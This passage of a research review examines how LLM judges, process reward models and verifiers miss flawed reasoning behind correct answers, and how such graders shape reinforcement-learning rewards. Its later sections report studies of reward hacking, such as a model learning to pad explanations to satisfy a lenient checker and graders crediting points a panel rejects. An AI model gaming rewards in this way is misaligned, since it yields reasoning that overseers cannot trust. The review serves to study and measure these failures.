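With an accuracy of 98% and 48 arguments per group, this gives 2.3 points. The competition's combined score divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so an unbiased system with these results would get less than half the score of a perfect one. Kartáč and colleagues ranked 19th of 35 on the test set, with an accuracy of 95.3% and a content effect of 3.2. By the same calculation that gave 2.3 points, an unbiased system with their accuracy would have an expected content effect of about 3.5.

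Only four of the entries had a content effect that chance could not easily explain. This doesn't show that language models have stopped confusing truth with validity, because some of these systems left the verdict to a program, and a test with 48 arguments per group could easily miss a moderate bias. The small Qwen3 model, tested on more arguments, had a content effect of 14.7 points, well above the 4 or so that chance would produce.

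Some of the labels in the training data were wrong. For example, the dataset labeled this valid argument as invalid: all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so all birds are flightless. Of the 21 apparent mistakes that Kartáč and colleagues' system made on the 500 training examples, ten came from labels like this one, and only two were clearly the system's own. The test set seems free of this type of error.

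### False explanations written to order

Syllogisms have a precise standard of validity, which everyday explanations lack. The "right for wrong reason" test by Mancoridis and Hitzig covers a much wider range of arguments. In this test, models write deliberately false explanations of correct answers and then check them. The questions come from MMLU and BBH, two collections of exam questions and reasoning puzzles, and from three sets on medicine, finance and professional work. The ten models are four versions of GPT, two each of Claude and Gemini, and one each from DeepSeek and Mistral.

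Overall, the models identified 79% of their own deliberately false explanations as wrong. In the companion test, they confirmed 83% of the correct explanations. Results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Correct explanations confirmed | False explanations identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 67% |
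| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 47% |

Each of these figures rests on only a few dozen explanations, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is too large to be chance. GPT-4o is an older model, so it is unlikely to be that much better at recognising a false explanation. GPT-5 may have written explanations that were not clearly false, or false ones too subtle for it to catch when it reread them. GPT-4o's errors may have been as crude as the one in the prompt, where two and two make five.

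Mancoridis and Hitzig don't report checking whether the explanations were really false. They had GPT-5-Pro audit 200 outputs from all twelve tests, but told it to check only the format, not whether the content was correct. It approved 163. The researchers then read 20 of the outputs themselves and found that all followed the instructions. If they drew those 20 evenly from the twelve tests, only one or two were deliberately false explanations of correct answers. The 79% therefore measures how often a model agrees with its own earlier intention, not how often it detects bad explanations.

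A third test asked for correct answers with incomplete explanations, and the models called only 46% of these incomplete. The result resembles the missing steps in VAIR, but many of the apparent failures could be reasonable verdicts, because the prompt's example of an incomplete explanation is arguably complete. It asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and explains that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that a full justification would also have to rule out other divisors, such as 5, but every composite number below 25 has a factor of 2 or 3. The explanation also rules out the other three options.

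### A true conclusion with a false cause

Someone might argue, "My uncle took up smoking at 20 and developed lung cancer at 60. Smoking therefore causes lung cancer." The conclusion is true, but inferring a cause from the order of two events in one person's life is a fallacy known as *post hoc*. The uncle did many other things before he was 60, and nothing in the argument justifies singling out smoking.

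Two variations would show whether a judge is marking the argument or the conclusion. In the first, the uncle takes up chess at 20 instead of smoking, and the argument concludes that chess causes lung cancer. The reasoning is the same, but the conclusion is false. The second keeps the true conclusion and gives good evidence for it: smokers develop lung cancer far more often than otherwise similar people who don't smoke, and their risk falls after they quit. A careful judge asked to mark only the reasoning would give both arguments about the uncle the same low mark, and the comparison of smokers with non-smokers a much higher one. A judge that relied on the conclusion would give both arguments about smoking a high mark and only the one about chess a low mark.

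No study seems to have measured how often LLM judges take off marks for a false cause behind a true conclusion. *CLEAR-3K* comes closest, since some of its pairs join two true statements with a false "because", but it asks the model directly whether one statement explains the other. CALM included science questions and kept the final answers the same, but its rewrites scrambled the whole argument. Some of the false explanations in the study by Mancoridis and Hitzig probably contain false causes, but the study doesn't count them separately.

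Such an experiment would also be harder to mark than one with syllogisms, because evidence for a cause comes in degrees, whereas a valid syllogism with true premises guarantees its conclusion. A reader who already knows that smoking causes cancer could take the uncle's story as an illustration, and might reasonably think that smoking probably caused this case. The reader would be supplying the missing evidence, as graders supplied the missing subtraction in the cyclist's solution. To prevent this, the instructions would have to say that the argument must establish the conclusion for someone who doesn't already accept it.

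### Naming a fallacy and penalising it

Many tests of fallacy detection show a model an argument and ask whether it contains a fallacy, or which one. A good score shows that the model can recognise the error when asked to look for it. An ordinary grading prompt gives no such hint, so the judge has to notice the error, decide that it matters, and take off marks even if the answer is otherwise clear, helpful and correct.

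These tests mostly measure the first ability. SemEval's entrants knew that only validity mattered. Mancoridis and Hitzig's prompt goes further and asks whether the answer is correct but comes with "incorrect or misleading reasoning", which practically tells the model what to look for. The same models could well miss more bad explanations when asked for an overall mark out of ten.

A judge can penalize a flaw in reasoning without correctly identifying it, and the reverse also happens. GPT-4-Turbo ruled against answers whose logic CALM had broken but often misidentified fallacy oversight, while GPT-oss-20B pointed out the gap in the firefighters' solution and still passed it.

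Researchers could measure the difference between recognising a fallacy and penalising it by giving a judge the same arguments twice, once to grade and once with a direct question about fallacies. Suppose the judge identifies the fallacy in 90 of 100 arguments when asked, but takes off marks for only 60. Then it failed to penalise at least 30 fallacies that it could recognise. Telling the judge to look for fallacies might help with those, but would do little for the ten it can't identify.

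### Law

In law, the grounds for a ruling matter at least as much as the ruling, and exams reflect this. In the written part of the exam for the Polish National Board of Appeal, candidates receive the facts of a dispute over a public contract and write the judgment. Choosing and applying the right provisions earns many more marks than deciding for the right party.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared the marks that the examining committee and GPT-4o gave to judgments written by three language models. GPT-4o had the criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and a fundamental error meant failure regardless of the total.

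| Author of the judgment | Ruling, according to the committee | Legal provisions (of 30): committee | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Flawed | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Largely correct | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | Missed the central legal issue | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

Claude's judgment comes closest to a right answer with bad reasoning. The committee considered the ruling largely correct, but the text cited articles that don't exist, misread a key provision and contradicted itself. GPT-4o gave the judgment the highest mark of the three.

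The correct ruling probably doesn't explain that mark, because GPT-4o gave almost as many points to the judgments in the other two rows, which got the ruling wrong, even though it had the correct analysis in front of it. It seems to have been lenient about everything, including conclusions. Style is a plausible reason, at least for the two stronger texts. GPT-4.1's judgment looked so professional that it impressed even the committee until they read it more closely and found the errors.

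The marks for logic are less useful than those for legal provisions, because the committee and GPT-4o may not have been marking the same thing. The committee marked the logical flow of the reasoning out of 10, while the matching criterion in GPT-4o's list was whether the operative part of the judgment is complete, enforceable and justified. GPT-4o's marks in that column are 10, 9 and 9, against the committee's 7, 5 and 0.

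One LLM judge, now old, scored three bad legal judgments 51 to 77 points too high. Karp and colleagues draw a much broader lesson, that using language models as evaluators in law is premature and potentially hazardous without human checks. Their advice may be sensible, but three texts written for a single case can't show how often LLM judges excuse bad legal reasoning, or whether newer ones still do.

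### Medicine

A correct diagnosis based on poor reasoning can be dangerous, because the same reasoning may fail with the next patient. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used LLM judges in health care. It warns that such judges may overestimate the quality of reasoning and overvalue fluent but weakly argued answers. These are general warnings based on earlier work, and the review does not report how often judges accept a correct diagnosis with bad reasoning.

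Where the studies compared judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied a lot between tasks. A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still miss every case of bad reasoning. If 5 of 100 answers pair a correct diagnosis with poor reasoning, a judge could pass all five and still agree with the experts 95% of the time by matching them on the rest. Researchers would have to report those five answers separately to find the failure.

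Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated their tests on 49 medical concepts, such as chest pain and seizure management. On average, models identified about 86% of their own deliberately false explanations as wrong, but called only about 44% of the incomplete ones incomplete. The same doubts apply here because nobody checked the explanations independently.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these results with 215 physician-confirmed mistakes by AI systems. In one case, a patient reported fainting at work and having high blood sugar, and the AI system didn't properly follow up on the fainting. Models with higher self-consistency across all twelve tests also repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for their accuracy on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in self-consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating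 a mistake. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma.

The link between consistency and mistakes comes from differences between only about nine models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. Without the test that used incomplete explanations, the link shrinks by almost half and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the small number of models.

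Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that models that endorse incomplete reasoning also leave out important medical advice. But a model scores well on this test by calling its own explanation incomplete, which is criticizing the explanation, not endorsing it. A simpler possibility is that weaker models write explanations with obvious gaps and also make more medical mistakes, while stronger models write explanations that remain adequate even when told to leave something out. In that case, a high score would reflect the gaps in the explanation more than the model's ability to judge it.

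## Checking each step instead of the whole solution

Grading each step separately should make a grader rely less on the final answer, because most steps don't contain it. Researchers either train a process reward model to score steps or prompt an ordinary language model to check one step at a time. Both methods still overlook fallacies, and process reward models have particular trouble with omitted steps.

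### From step scores to a verdict

A process reward model gives each step of a solution a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the step is sound. Its input is the question and the solution up to that step. Sun and colleagues rejected a solution if its lowest step score was below 0.5. The invented scores below illustrate this rule for a solution of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 whose second step is false.

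| Step | Score | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtract 2x from both sides: 2x + 7 = −5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2. Subtract 7 from both sides: 2x = −10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3. Divide by 2: x = −6 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 4. The answer is −6 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

The lowest score is 0.12, so the solution fails despite its right answer. The average is 0.59, so a rule based on the average would have passed it.

Taking the lowest score fits the idea that one bad step breaks an argument, but it makes false rejections more common in long solutions. If a model wrongly scores 3% of sound steps below 0.5, and those mistakes are independent, it will reject 26% of sound ten-step solutions. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which uses step scores to select solutions for training, got better results with the average than with the lowest score, and suggests this is because one badly scored step affects the average less. The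 lowest-score rule also penalizes harmless errors, such as the cancelling sign errors in the extra check at the end of the password solution.

### Finding the earliest error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task that much of the later work uses. A model receives a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and must name the earliest faulty step or answer −1 if there is none. Only the earliest error counts, because the steps after it are hard to label. If a solver writes x = 2 instead of x = 3, the next line may follow correctly from the wrong number, which makes it unclear whether that line is also an error.

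The 3,400 solutions came from twelve Qwen and Llama models. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labelled them, and Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, which excluded about 30%. Half of the remaining solutions had the right answer, and the share of these with a faulty step rose steeply as the problems got harder.

| Source of the problems | Right answers | With a faulty step | Share |
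|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The rates are for models from 2024. The Omni-MATH rate is close to the one for MathOlympiadEval, where about half of the right answers had unsound solutions.

The F1 score in ProcessBench, unlike the one Guo and colleagues use, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that rejects every solution scores zero. The early process reward models did badly. Math-Shepherd, trained on automatically labelled steps, averaged 31.5, while GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt averaged 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9.

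Zheng and colleagues also trained their own process reward model on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human-written step labels. The model averaged 56.5 and also beat Math-Shepherd on the hardest problems, 44.3 to 23.8. The two models were built on different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

A good ProcessBench score doesn't prove that a step checker avoids fallacy oversight. Of the 2,221 solutions with a faulty step, 1,700 also have a wrong answer, so a checker could do well overall and still miss many of the 521 with a correct answer. But the checker has to name the faulty step, which makes it harder to pass the test by solving the problem and comparing answers.

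### Newer and harder tests

Process reward models have improved slowly on ProcessBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a model from early 2025, still had the best overall result in the paper's comparison.

The same family of models does much worse on recent olympiad problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 such problems, most of which have no short final answer to check against. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score for identifying the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 had the highest score on Hard2Verify, 69.7.

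The weaker models failed because they accepted almost every step. When asked for a verdict on each one, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught only about 14% of the faulty ones, as estimated from its two published averages. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 94% and 79%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as a general result. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation.

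Pandit and colleagues also tested whether models score higher when they label every step instead of naming only the first faulty one. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Of the 23 models, 12 improved and 11 got worse. The most capable models gained the most, so labelling every step seems to help mainly when the model can already detect the error.

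Longer reasoning helped more than repeated attempts. GPT-oss-20B's score for labelling steps rose from 59.7 at low reasoning effort to 70.9 at high effort. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts barely changed the low-effort score.

A simpler alternative is to ask for separate verdicts on the derivation and the answer, and to accept a solution only if both are positive. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,530 expert-labelled solutions to college-level problems in mathematics and science. The set included only solutions on which GPT-oss-120B had given conflicting verdicts over eight attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro still classified 88.6% of them correctly and GPT-5 88.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 77.0% correctly without extended reasoning and 86.0% with it. In a preliminary sample from several models, human annotators found that 17% of all responses had a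 right answer but a flawed derivation.

### Process reward models on VAIR

VAIR tests more directly whether step scores keep a right answer from swaying a grader. Sun and colleagues ran it on three process reward models and on Jev, a decision model that rates the whole solution at once. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which caught the most flaws, rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. The lowest rejection rate among the four models for flawed solutions with right answers was 41.6%.

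Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. Its overall rate implies that it caught about 65% of the other two kinds combined (missing premises and shuffled steps). As with the LLM graders, the academic jargon in the circular solutions may have made them easy to reject.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's catch rate of 67.8% is better than GPT 5's 51.6% and worse than Claude Fable 5's 83.4%. But it also rejected 20.7% of the sound solutions, the highest rate of the four models in this test and more than twice that of the harshest LLM grader. Some of its success therefore comes from being strict with all solutions. If it would have rejected 20.7% of the solutions with a missing step even when nothing was missing, it would need to detect the gap in only about 36% of the rest to reach 49%.

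A stricter threshold would probably not help much. In the flawed solutions with wrong answers, the lowest score so far fell below 0.5, on average, before the middle of the solution. In the flawed solutions that the model accepted, the lowest score stayed above 0.8 to the end, as it did in the sound ones. Raising the threshold enough to reject those flawed solutions would also reject many sound ones.

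### How a bad step gets a good label

Sun and colleagues offer two conjectures about these failures but test neither. One is that process reward models give too little weight to context. In the solution about Jake's 52-hour show, 22 + 11 = 33 is correct arithmetic, and it is a bad opening step only because nothing has yet explained the 22 or the 11. A model that mostly checks whether each line is correct on its own would accept that step but still catch 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000, which is false in any context.

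The other conjecture is that the training labels are the cause. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so developers often automate it. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a language model receives the question and the solution up to a certain step, then finishes the solution several times. The step's label depends on how many of these continuations reach the right answer. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), the process reward model is trained to predict the estimated success rate itself.

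Suppose a language model continues ten times from the false step 2x = −10 in the equation above. A weak model might divide by 2 and answer −5 in eight cases, reaching the right answer of −6 in only two. The label is then 0.2, which correctly marks the step as bad. A stronger model might check −5 in the original equation, find that the two sides differ, and go back to correct the mistake. If it reaches −6 in seven of the ten continuations, the same false step gets a label of 0.7.

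A step that skips reasoning is even more likely to get a good label, because the continuations have no false statement to recover from. In the cyclist's solution, "40 miles remain, so the stops are 25 miles apart" already contains the right answer. All ten continuations would probably end in 25, so the step would get a label of 1.0. A process reward model trained on many such labels would learn to give high scores to steps with gaps like this.

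The method can also underrate correct steps. If a problem is so hard that only one continuation in ten succeeds, a correct first step gets a label of 0.1. The label measures how often a particular model reaches the answer from that step, and Pandit and colleagues point out that this is different from whether the step is correct.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the paper behind the Qwen models, found automatic labels noisier than those from an LLM judge or from people. It therefore kept only solutions for which the continuations and an LLM judge placed the error at the same step. Only about 40% of the data remained, but a model trained on it did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the automatic labels. However, this filter might not remove gaps, because the continuations would still succeed and the LLM judge might also fill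 in the missing step.

The ProcessBench results fit the conjecture that automatic labels cause models to overlook missing steps, because the model trained on human labels outperformed Math-Shepherd. Running that model on VAIR would be a better test, but Sun and colleagues did not try it. If the conjecture is right, the model should overlook fewer missing steps than comparable models trained on automatic labels.

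### ParaStepVerifier and a list of errors

Guo and colleagues' ParaStepVerifier needs no special training. It splits a solution into steps, joins very short steps to their neighbours, and sends each step to a language model in a separate request. Each request includes the problem and all the steps, but the model must decide whether the step it is checking follows from the problem and the earlier steps alone.

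The prompt also lists errors to look for: guessing, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. If any step fails, so does the solution. (A solution with only one step gets a single check with the same list.)

On MathOlympiadEval, ParaStepVerifier raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score from 75.89% to 83.39%, just above the 83.26% that the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as a plain judge. The estimated cost of grading the whole collection with Flash rose from $0.37 to $0.97, compared with $9.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running the requests in parallel kept the time to about half an hour.

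But most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain came from the list. The model scored 82.78% when Guo and colleagues added the same list to a prompt that grades the whole solution at once. Checking the steps separately without the list lowered the score to 73.68%.

| Judge | Whole solution | Whole solution, with list | Separate steps | Separate steps, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.91% | 66.67% | 57.56% | 74.29% |
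| o1-mini | 60.75% | 65.16% | 68.64% | 71.37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.75% | 77.05% | 71.62% | 82.63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.89% | 82.78% | 73.68% | 83.39% |

Both changes helped the other three judges, and separate steps helped o1-mini more than the list did. The list may work partly because it offsets the prompt's assumption that the solution is correct. Someone with limited compute could start by adding the list to a single prompt, then check whether separate steps help enough to justify the extra compute.

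Guo and colleagues don't report false rejections, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 scores on the 56 OpenMathReasoning solutions again reveal them.

| Method | Flawed solutions caught (of 26) | Sound solutions rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | 16 | 9 |
| Whole solution, with list | 22 | 12 |
| Separate steps | 16 | 11 |
| Separate steps, with list | 22 | 10 |

When the prompt already included the list, checking each step separately didn't catch more flawed solutions, but it wrongly rejected two fewer sound ones. The full method still rejected a third of the sound solutions.

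Guo and colleagues emphasise larger gains on long solutions. For solutions with more than nine steps, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 66.67% with the list alone to 85.71% with ParaStepVerifier. However, all eight scores they publish for these solutions are consistent with only four of the solutions being flawed. In that case, catching one more flawed solution could account for the whole improvement.

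### Flaws that lie between the steps

By design, step checking can miss a flaw that no single step contains. Read literally, Guo and colleagues' definition of a correct step allows the cyclist's missing subtraction. The problem gives all three distances, so it follows that the stops are 25 miles apart, even though the solution never shows why. A one-line solution that states the right answer would also pass, because the answer to a well-posed problem follows from the problem. To reject such solutions, a step checker also needs a rule about how much a step may leave out.

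A circular argument can escape step-by-step checking in a similar way. If a solution assumes its answer early on, such as that there are 20 trucks, every later step may follow correctly from that assumption. The checker will then miss the error unless it rejects the assumption when it first appears.

An argument can also fail by leaving out cases, even if its treatment of the others is correct. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that splits a problem into cases and then treats only one. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, but the human annotators objected that a branch was missing. A checker can catch this only by comparing the conclusion with everything the proof was supposed to cover.

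ParaStepVerifier may have extra difficulty with shuffled solutions because its prompt includes the later steps. In the solution about Jake's show, those steps explain where the 22 and the 11 come from. The model is instructed to judge only from what comes earlier, but it could still use the later explanation and overlook the gap. Guo and colleagues tested the method on errors that models made naturally, so its performance on shuffled steps is unknown.

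### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every line follows from its stated grounds by a permitted rule. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* uses proof checkers in ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in simple symbolic logic and equations. Models write, check and repair proofs, and the checker ignores minor notation errors but reports the first substantive error.

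A proof checker avoids several weaknesses of LLM judges. It gives the same verdict every time, is unaffected by elegant writing, and gives no credit for a true conclusion without a valid derivation. It can also catch gaps that a language model would fill in. In *LogicGraph*, for example, the program caught a step that left out the rule connecting two facts.

ProofGrid also offers some support for checking steps separately. Models often wrote proofs containing an inference that they rejected when they saw it on its own. But this compares writing with checking, so it doesn't establish that a grader would miss the same errors when reading a whole solution.

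The checker verifies only the formal proof. It can't establish that the premises are true or that the symbols correctly express the original question. A language model that translates an ordinary solution into formal notation may also repair the solution. It could add the line 40 − 15 = 25 to the cyclist's solution, and the checker would accept a step that the student never wrote. Someone would have to compare the translation with the original to notice the added line.

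Both methods are harder to apply outside mathematics and logic. *FindTheFlaws* treats it as an open question whether models trained on step labels in mathematics can find errors in medicine or law, where arguments don't divide so clearly into steps. Formal checking needs agreed rules, and none exist for deciding how much evidence is enough to show that smoking causes lung cancer, so a person or a language model still has to judge that step.

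## Graders as a source of training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the grader misses a flaw in an attempt, the model may learn to repeat it. The grader may be a program that compares only final answers, which gives an outcome reward, or an LLM judge that reads the whole solution.

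### Equal rewards for unequal solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give an example of a solution that reaches the right answer by luck. In a problem from the AIME competition, each vertex of an octagon is randomly coloured red or blue. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue vertex to a position that was originally red. For zero to four blue vertices, the numbers of colourings that work are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22, so the probability is 115/256. Qwen2.5-32B counted 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. The last three counts are wrong, but the total is still 115.

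A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a group of attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

| Attempt | Answer | Advantage, answer-only reward | Advantage, reward for sound solutions with right answers |
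|---|---|---|---|
| All counts right | Right | +1 | +1.73 |
| Three counts wrong, errors cancel | Right | +1 | −0.58 |
| All counts right, final addition wrong | Wrong | −1 | −0.58 |
| Three counts wrong, errors don't cancel | Wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

With an answer-only reward, training reinforces the first two attempts equally. An LLM judge that misses the wrong counts has the same effect.

### Do outcome rewards encourage shortcuts?

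Guo and colleagues infer from the unsound solutions in MathOlympiadEval that outcome rewards can encourage shortcuts. But they didn't train a model, and they didn't test how the two models that wrote the solutions reasoned before outcome training. Those models may have reasoned even worse then, in which case the outcome rewards improved their reasoning.

Wen and colleagues argue that outcome rewards indirectly favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Let α be the probability that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer, and β the probability that a flawed one does. If a share p of the attempts is sound, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, the expected advantages are

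sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so sound reasoning should become more common.

Suppose 20% of attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 90% of the time while flawed ones succeed 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42, and the expected advantage is about +0.97 for sound attempts and −0.24 for flawed ones. The lucky octagon solution still gets a positive advantage, but the average for flawed attempts is negative because most of them fail.

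The weakness of this argument is that it treats all flawed reasoning as one group. Suppose one shortcut, such as guessing a pattern from small cases, gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the average reward is still 0.42, the shortcut's expected advantage is about +0.77, so training reinforces it even while flawed reasoning as a whole declines. Training would start to discourage the shortcut only once the average reward passed 0.8, and it would never discourage one that always worked on the training problems. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could reinforce a model's existing biases if they happen to give right answers. Both sides can therefore be right, since outcome rewards can make reasoning sounder on average while still reinforcing the shortcuts that work.

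The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge if α is the share of sound solutions it accepts and β is the share of flawed ones it accepts. Even a fairly lenient judge could then improve a model's reasoning on average, but the flaws it usually misses would be the slowest to disappear. GPT-oss-20B accepted about 6% of the circular solutions in VAIR and 59% of those with a missing step. A model trained on its verdicts would be rewarded much more often for skipping steps than for arguing in circles.

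### A measure that depends on a judge

Models trained with outcome rewards usually do better than the original model on a single attempt, but the original often catches up when both get many attempts. In response to this puzzling result, Wen and colleagues propose an alternative to the usual measure, Pass@K, which is the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires that attempt's chain of thought to be correct. If 4 of 10 attempts have the right answer but only 1 of those 4 has a correct chain of thought, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

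The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model trained with outcome rewards. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up with or overtook the trained one on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The result is most convincing for AIME 2025 because those problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The benefit was less apparent on two easier collections and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

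Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves, and the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

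All these results rely on an LLM judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to decide which solutions are sound. The judge read each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for solutions that passed at least once, in a majority of readings, or every time. They reason that requiring three passes makes false acceptances exponentially rarer, but this holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent from one reading to the next. A judge with a 30% chance of missing any flaw on each reading would pass 2.7% of flawed solutions all three times, while a judge that always misses the same 30% of flaws would still pass 30% of them.

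The manual checks don't show how often this happens. Wen and colleagues examined difficult cases and report that at least one of the three rules always gave the correct label. But whenever the readings disagree, the "at least once" and "every time" rules give opposite labels, so one of them must be correct. In one printed case, a solution to a tetrahedron problem sets up some faulty formulas and then states the right answer, 104, without calculating it. The judge objected to a formula and some matrix entries, but its printed comments don't mention the missing calculation.

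False acceptances matter more when K is large, because one is enough to count a problem as solved. If a model reaches the right answer by luck in 10 of 1,024 attempts and the judge accepts each with a probability of 10%, the problem has a 65% chance of being counted as solved. This would help whichever model guesses more, probably the original one, so it could hide part of the trained model's lead. A more worrying possibility is that the trained model's flawed solutions may be more convincing to the judge, which would exaggerate the lead. Experts could check for this by labeling a random sample of accepted solutions from both models.

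Outcome training certainly doesn't remove the problem, as the AIME results of the model that Mang and colleagues trained only on final answers show.

### Training with an exact check

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using a task in which a program can check the reasons exactly. A model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action, citing features such as the user's role or the tool involved. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, the program can work out which features determine each decision. It scores the cited features from 0 to 1, deducting for irrelevant and missing ones.

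Before reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.731 on rules that were not in its training data. After 150 steps with the exact reward, it averaged 0.871 over two runs. With a reward for the decision alone, it ended at 0.714, a drop small enough to be chance. The model already gave the right decision in nearly every attempt, so the attempts in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. In Wen and colleagues' terms, α and β were both close to 1. Outcome rewards therefore didn't encourage bad reasons here, but they couldn't improve the model's reasons either.

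A lenient check of the reasons did cause harm, because it rewarded the model for citing enough features to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, for example citing eight features when three were enough. The final model scored 0.940 on the lenient check, while its true score fell to 0.667. In all ten replication runs, this kind of check produced a worse model than the exact reward did, though the size of the loss varied and was statistically clear in only seven.

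Arunkumar and colleagues also report that using an LLM judge as a source of rewards did no harm. But the judge replaced only the part of the checker that identifies which features an explanation cites, which is much easier than deciding whether an argument is sound.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested LLM graders that used rubrics to award points to medical and science answers. A reference panel of models checked the points. During training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the stronger of the two tested, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the newly credited points in medicine and 19% to 28% in science. These shares didn't grow as training continued. The panel could be wrong, and the rubrics cover more than reasoning, so these figures don't measure how often graders miss fallacies.

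### A verifier and a check on its criticisms

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the most developed attempt to reward reasoning directly. They trained a verifier to grade proofs without a reference solution, then used its grades to train a model that writes proofs.

The verifier's training began with 17,503 competition problems. A language model wrote proofs for them, and experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 if a proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score s. If it followed the required format, its reward for predicting s′ was 1 − |s′ − s|.

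This is itself an outcome reward, so a verifier could correctly give a flawed proof 0.5, justify the score with a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Its training data were experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero.

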